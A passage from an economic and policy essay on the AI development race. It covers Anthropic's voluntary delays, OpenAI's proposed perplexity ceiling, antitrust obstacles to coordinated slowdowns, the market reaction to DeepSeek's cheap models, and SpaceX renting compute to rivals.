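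Amodei hopes for a "race to the top", in which Anthropic's good practices attract staff and customers and so push other companies to copy them. This works best if Anthropic is in the lead. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that staying in the lead also prompts others to race to build superintelligence, and that Amodei admits a company can influence its rivals from second place. On this view, even a sincere developer contributes to the race.

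The details of a proposal can be better evidence of motive than the fact that someone made it. A cartel would like rules that the companies enforce themselves and that shield them from lawsuits. Amodei asks for evaluators inside the companies and mandatory outside testing. He also opposes weakening liability and thinks states should generally be free to pass stricter laws than Congress. Those requests would not suit a company that only wanted protection from competition.

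A ceiling on capability limits the leader first and lets the others catch up, so accepting one is a bigger concession for the leader than for a company behind it. The delays Anthropic accepted before any agreement existed are even better evidence of willingness to hold back, because it had already given something up. Amodei says Anthropic has given up revenue or much of its lead "at many points" for its mission. Mowshowitz accepts that it sometimes does the right thing even when that hurts it in the short run, but says that at other times it doesn't, and that sometimes events leave it no choice.

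### OpenAI's proposed ceiling

On the day Amodei announced the delay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. The Next Web reported in November 2026 that a developer would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and that the limits would change over time. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring models by perplexity.

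Perplexity, another way of expressing the loss in the scaling formula, is 1 divided by the probability that a model typically gives to the correct next token. Lower perplexity means better prediction. With the corrected constants given earlier, a model trained with Chinchilla's compute has a perplexity of 7.2. Ten times the compute lowers it to 6.8, and a hundred times to 6.6. If training methods stayed the same, a lower limit of 6.8 on perplexity would therefore cap pretraining compute.

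Developers could stay within that limit and still make their models much more capable through post-training, as OpenAI did with GPT-5. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, made this objection in December when he published the company's figures and offered to work with OpenAI. He argued that perplexity misses much of a model's capability, is easy to manipulate, and would push labs towards more reinforcement learning.

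A limit of this kind might not reduce spending much, because developers could use the same chips for reinforcement learning or to serve customers. But it would allow a test, now missing, of how much spending comes from competition. If every developer accepted a binding limit and they all then signed fewer contracts for compute, a good part of the earlier spending must have come from competition. If they kept buying at the same rate, they must have needed the chips for customers or other research anyway.

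### Antitrust law

Competitors can't always legally agree to slow down. American antitrust law restricts agreements among competitors to limit what they produce or how fast they improve it, because such agreements usually leave customers with worse products at higher prices. A company can still slow down on its own, and the government can order every company to do so.

Chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI business on September 18, six days after Amodei's essay. The Associated Press reported that the subscribers called the leaders' public support for a slowdown an illegal agreement. Public statements are not obviously an agreement, and the companies kept releasing models. But the subscribers have a real interest at stake, because a slowdown would make customers wait longer for better models, whether or not the motive was safety.

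Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver that would let companies talk about safety. Altman said safety work did not have to wait for one. When the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, asked antitrust experts about the idea in November, most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Antitrust guidance might be enough for companies that want to share test results or security methods. It would help much less with an agreement on when to train the next model, which is closer to the kind of agreement antitrust law exists to prevent. An exemption would allow that agreement, but it would also help companies that wanted to use safety as an excuse to compete less.

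Antitrust law is therefore a reasonable explanation for the lack of a private deal, but not for the lack of all restraint. It didn't stop Anthropic from delaying a training run by itself, and it doesn't stop companies from asking Congress to bind them all, as Amodei did in November. Public announcements can also partly substitute for an agreement, since a company can delay first and see whether others follow. Early signs that others would follow were not promising. Constantin reported that the day before Amodei's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited self-improvement for the latest leap in its Gemini models.

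### DeepSeek's cheap models

In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that anyone could download and that performed about as well as OpenAI's best released model on many tests. R1 was built on V3, whose final training run took 2.788 million chip-hours, or about $5.6 million at $2 an hour, according to an earlier DeepSeek technical report. Many investors concluded that the large cloud companies were buying far too many chips, and on January 27 Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value.

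The big technology companies didn't cut their orders. Meta had announced three days before the crash that it would spend $60 billion to $65 billion that year, and it kept that plan afterward. Google announced $75 billion in early February, up from about $52 billion in 2024, and Amazon announced about $100 billion. All three raised their plans later in the year.

This is evidence against the idea that the companies had a fixed research goal, but much weaker evidence against the idea that researchers reinvest whatever they save. Investors had also misread the $5.6 million figure. DeepSeek stated in its report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, where most research compute goes.

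The commercial explanation predicted more spending if customers responded strongly enough to lower prices. If the price of AI falls tenfold and the price elasticity is 1.1, customers use 12.6 times as much and their total spending rises by 26%. With an elasticity of 0.8, their spending falls by 37%. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, made the optimistic case at the time, saying that AI use would soar as AI became more efficient. He had an interest in this view because Microsoft sells cloud computing, but the rapid growth of AI revenue since then suggests that he was right.

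Rivalry could explain the response too, but only if the leaders could copy DeepSeek. Take two firms competing for a prize of $1,000 billion, and suppose that one finds a method that makes its compute ten times as effective. Each firm then spends

1,000 × 10 ÷ (1 + 10)² = $83 billion

instead of $250 billion. The firm with the method can win cheaply, and the other has little hope of catching up by spending more. Once both have the method, each goes back to spending $250 billion. DeepSeek published much of what it had done, so American developers could adopt it quickly, and the contest model then predicts no lasting change.

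These events therefore fit both a commercial explanation and a race. The cloud giants had ordered many of their chips and started their buildings before R1 was released, so their plans could not have changed much in a few weeks. Their later spending increases are more informative because the companies had had months to reconsider by then.

### SpaceX as a landlord

SpaceX has rented compute to Google and Anthropic, including capacity it built to train Grok. Such deals would be foolish in a race that only one developer could win, but if developers divide a limited market, the rent can make up for the lost market share. At the end of 2025, SpaceX had about 10% of the compute held by the five best-resourced developers. Suppose it rents half of its chips to Anthropic for $15 billion a year, the rate in the May agreement. If each developer's share of the market matches its share of compute, SpaceX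 gives up 5% of the market. The deal pays unless the whole market is worth more than $300 billion a year to the developers. A market worth only $67 billion a year to them would explain what the five spent in 2025, so on these rough numbers SpaceX was right to rent.

The deal has a simpler commercial explanation. Chips go to whoever can earn the most with them, and Anthropic had more customers waiting than Grok did. SpaceX collects rent whether or not its own models succeed, and it can end the May agreement on 90 days' notice if it needs the chips itself.

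Anthropic's side of the deal is more consistent with rivalry, since it may have paid a competitor well above the usual rate rather than wait for cheaper chips. But its customers were also in a hurry, so the premium can't be attributed to rivalry alone.

The chips stayed in use when SpaceX used fewer of them for its own models. While compute is this scarce, a developer that gives up capacity for safety reasons may just pass it to a competitor. A developer that wants to slow the whole field would have to keep paying for its chips and use them for something other than capability research.
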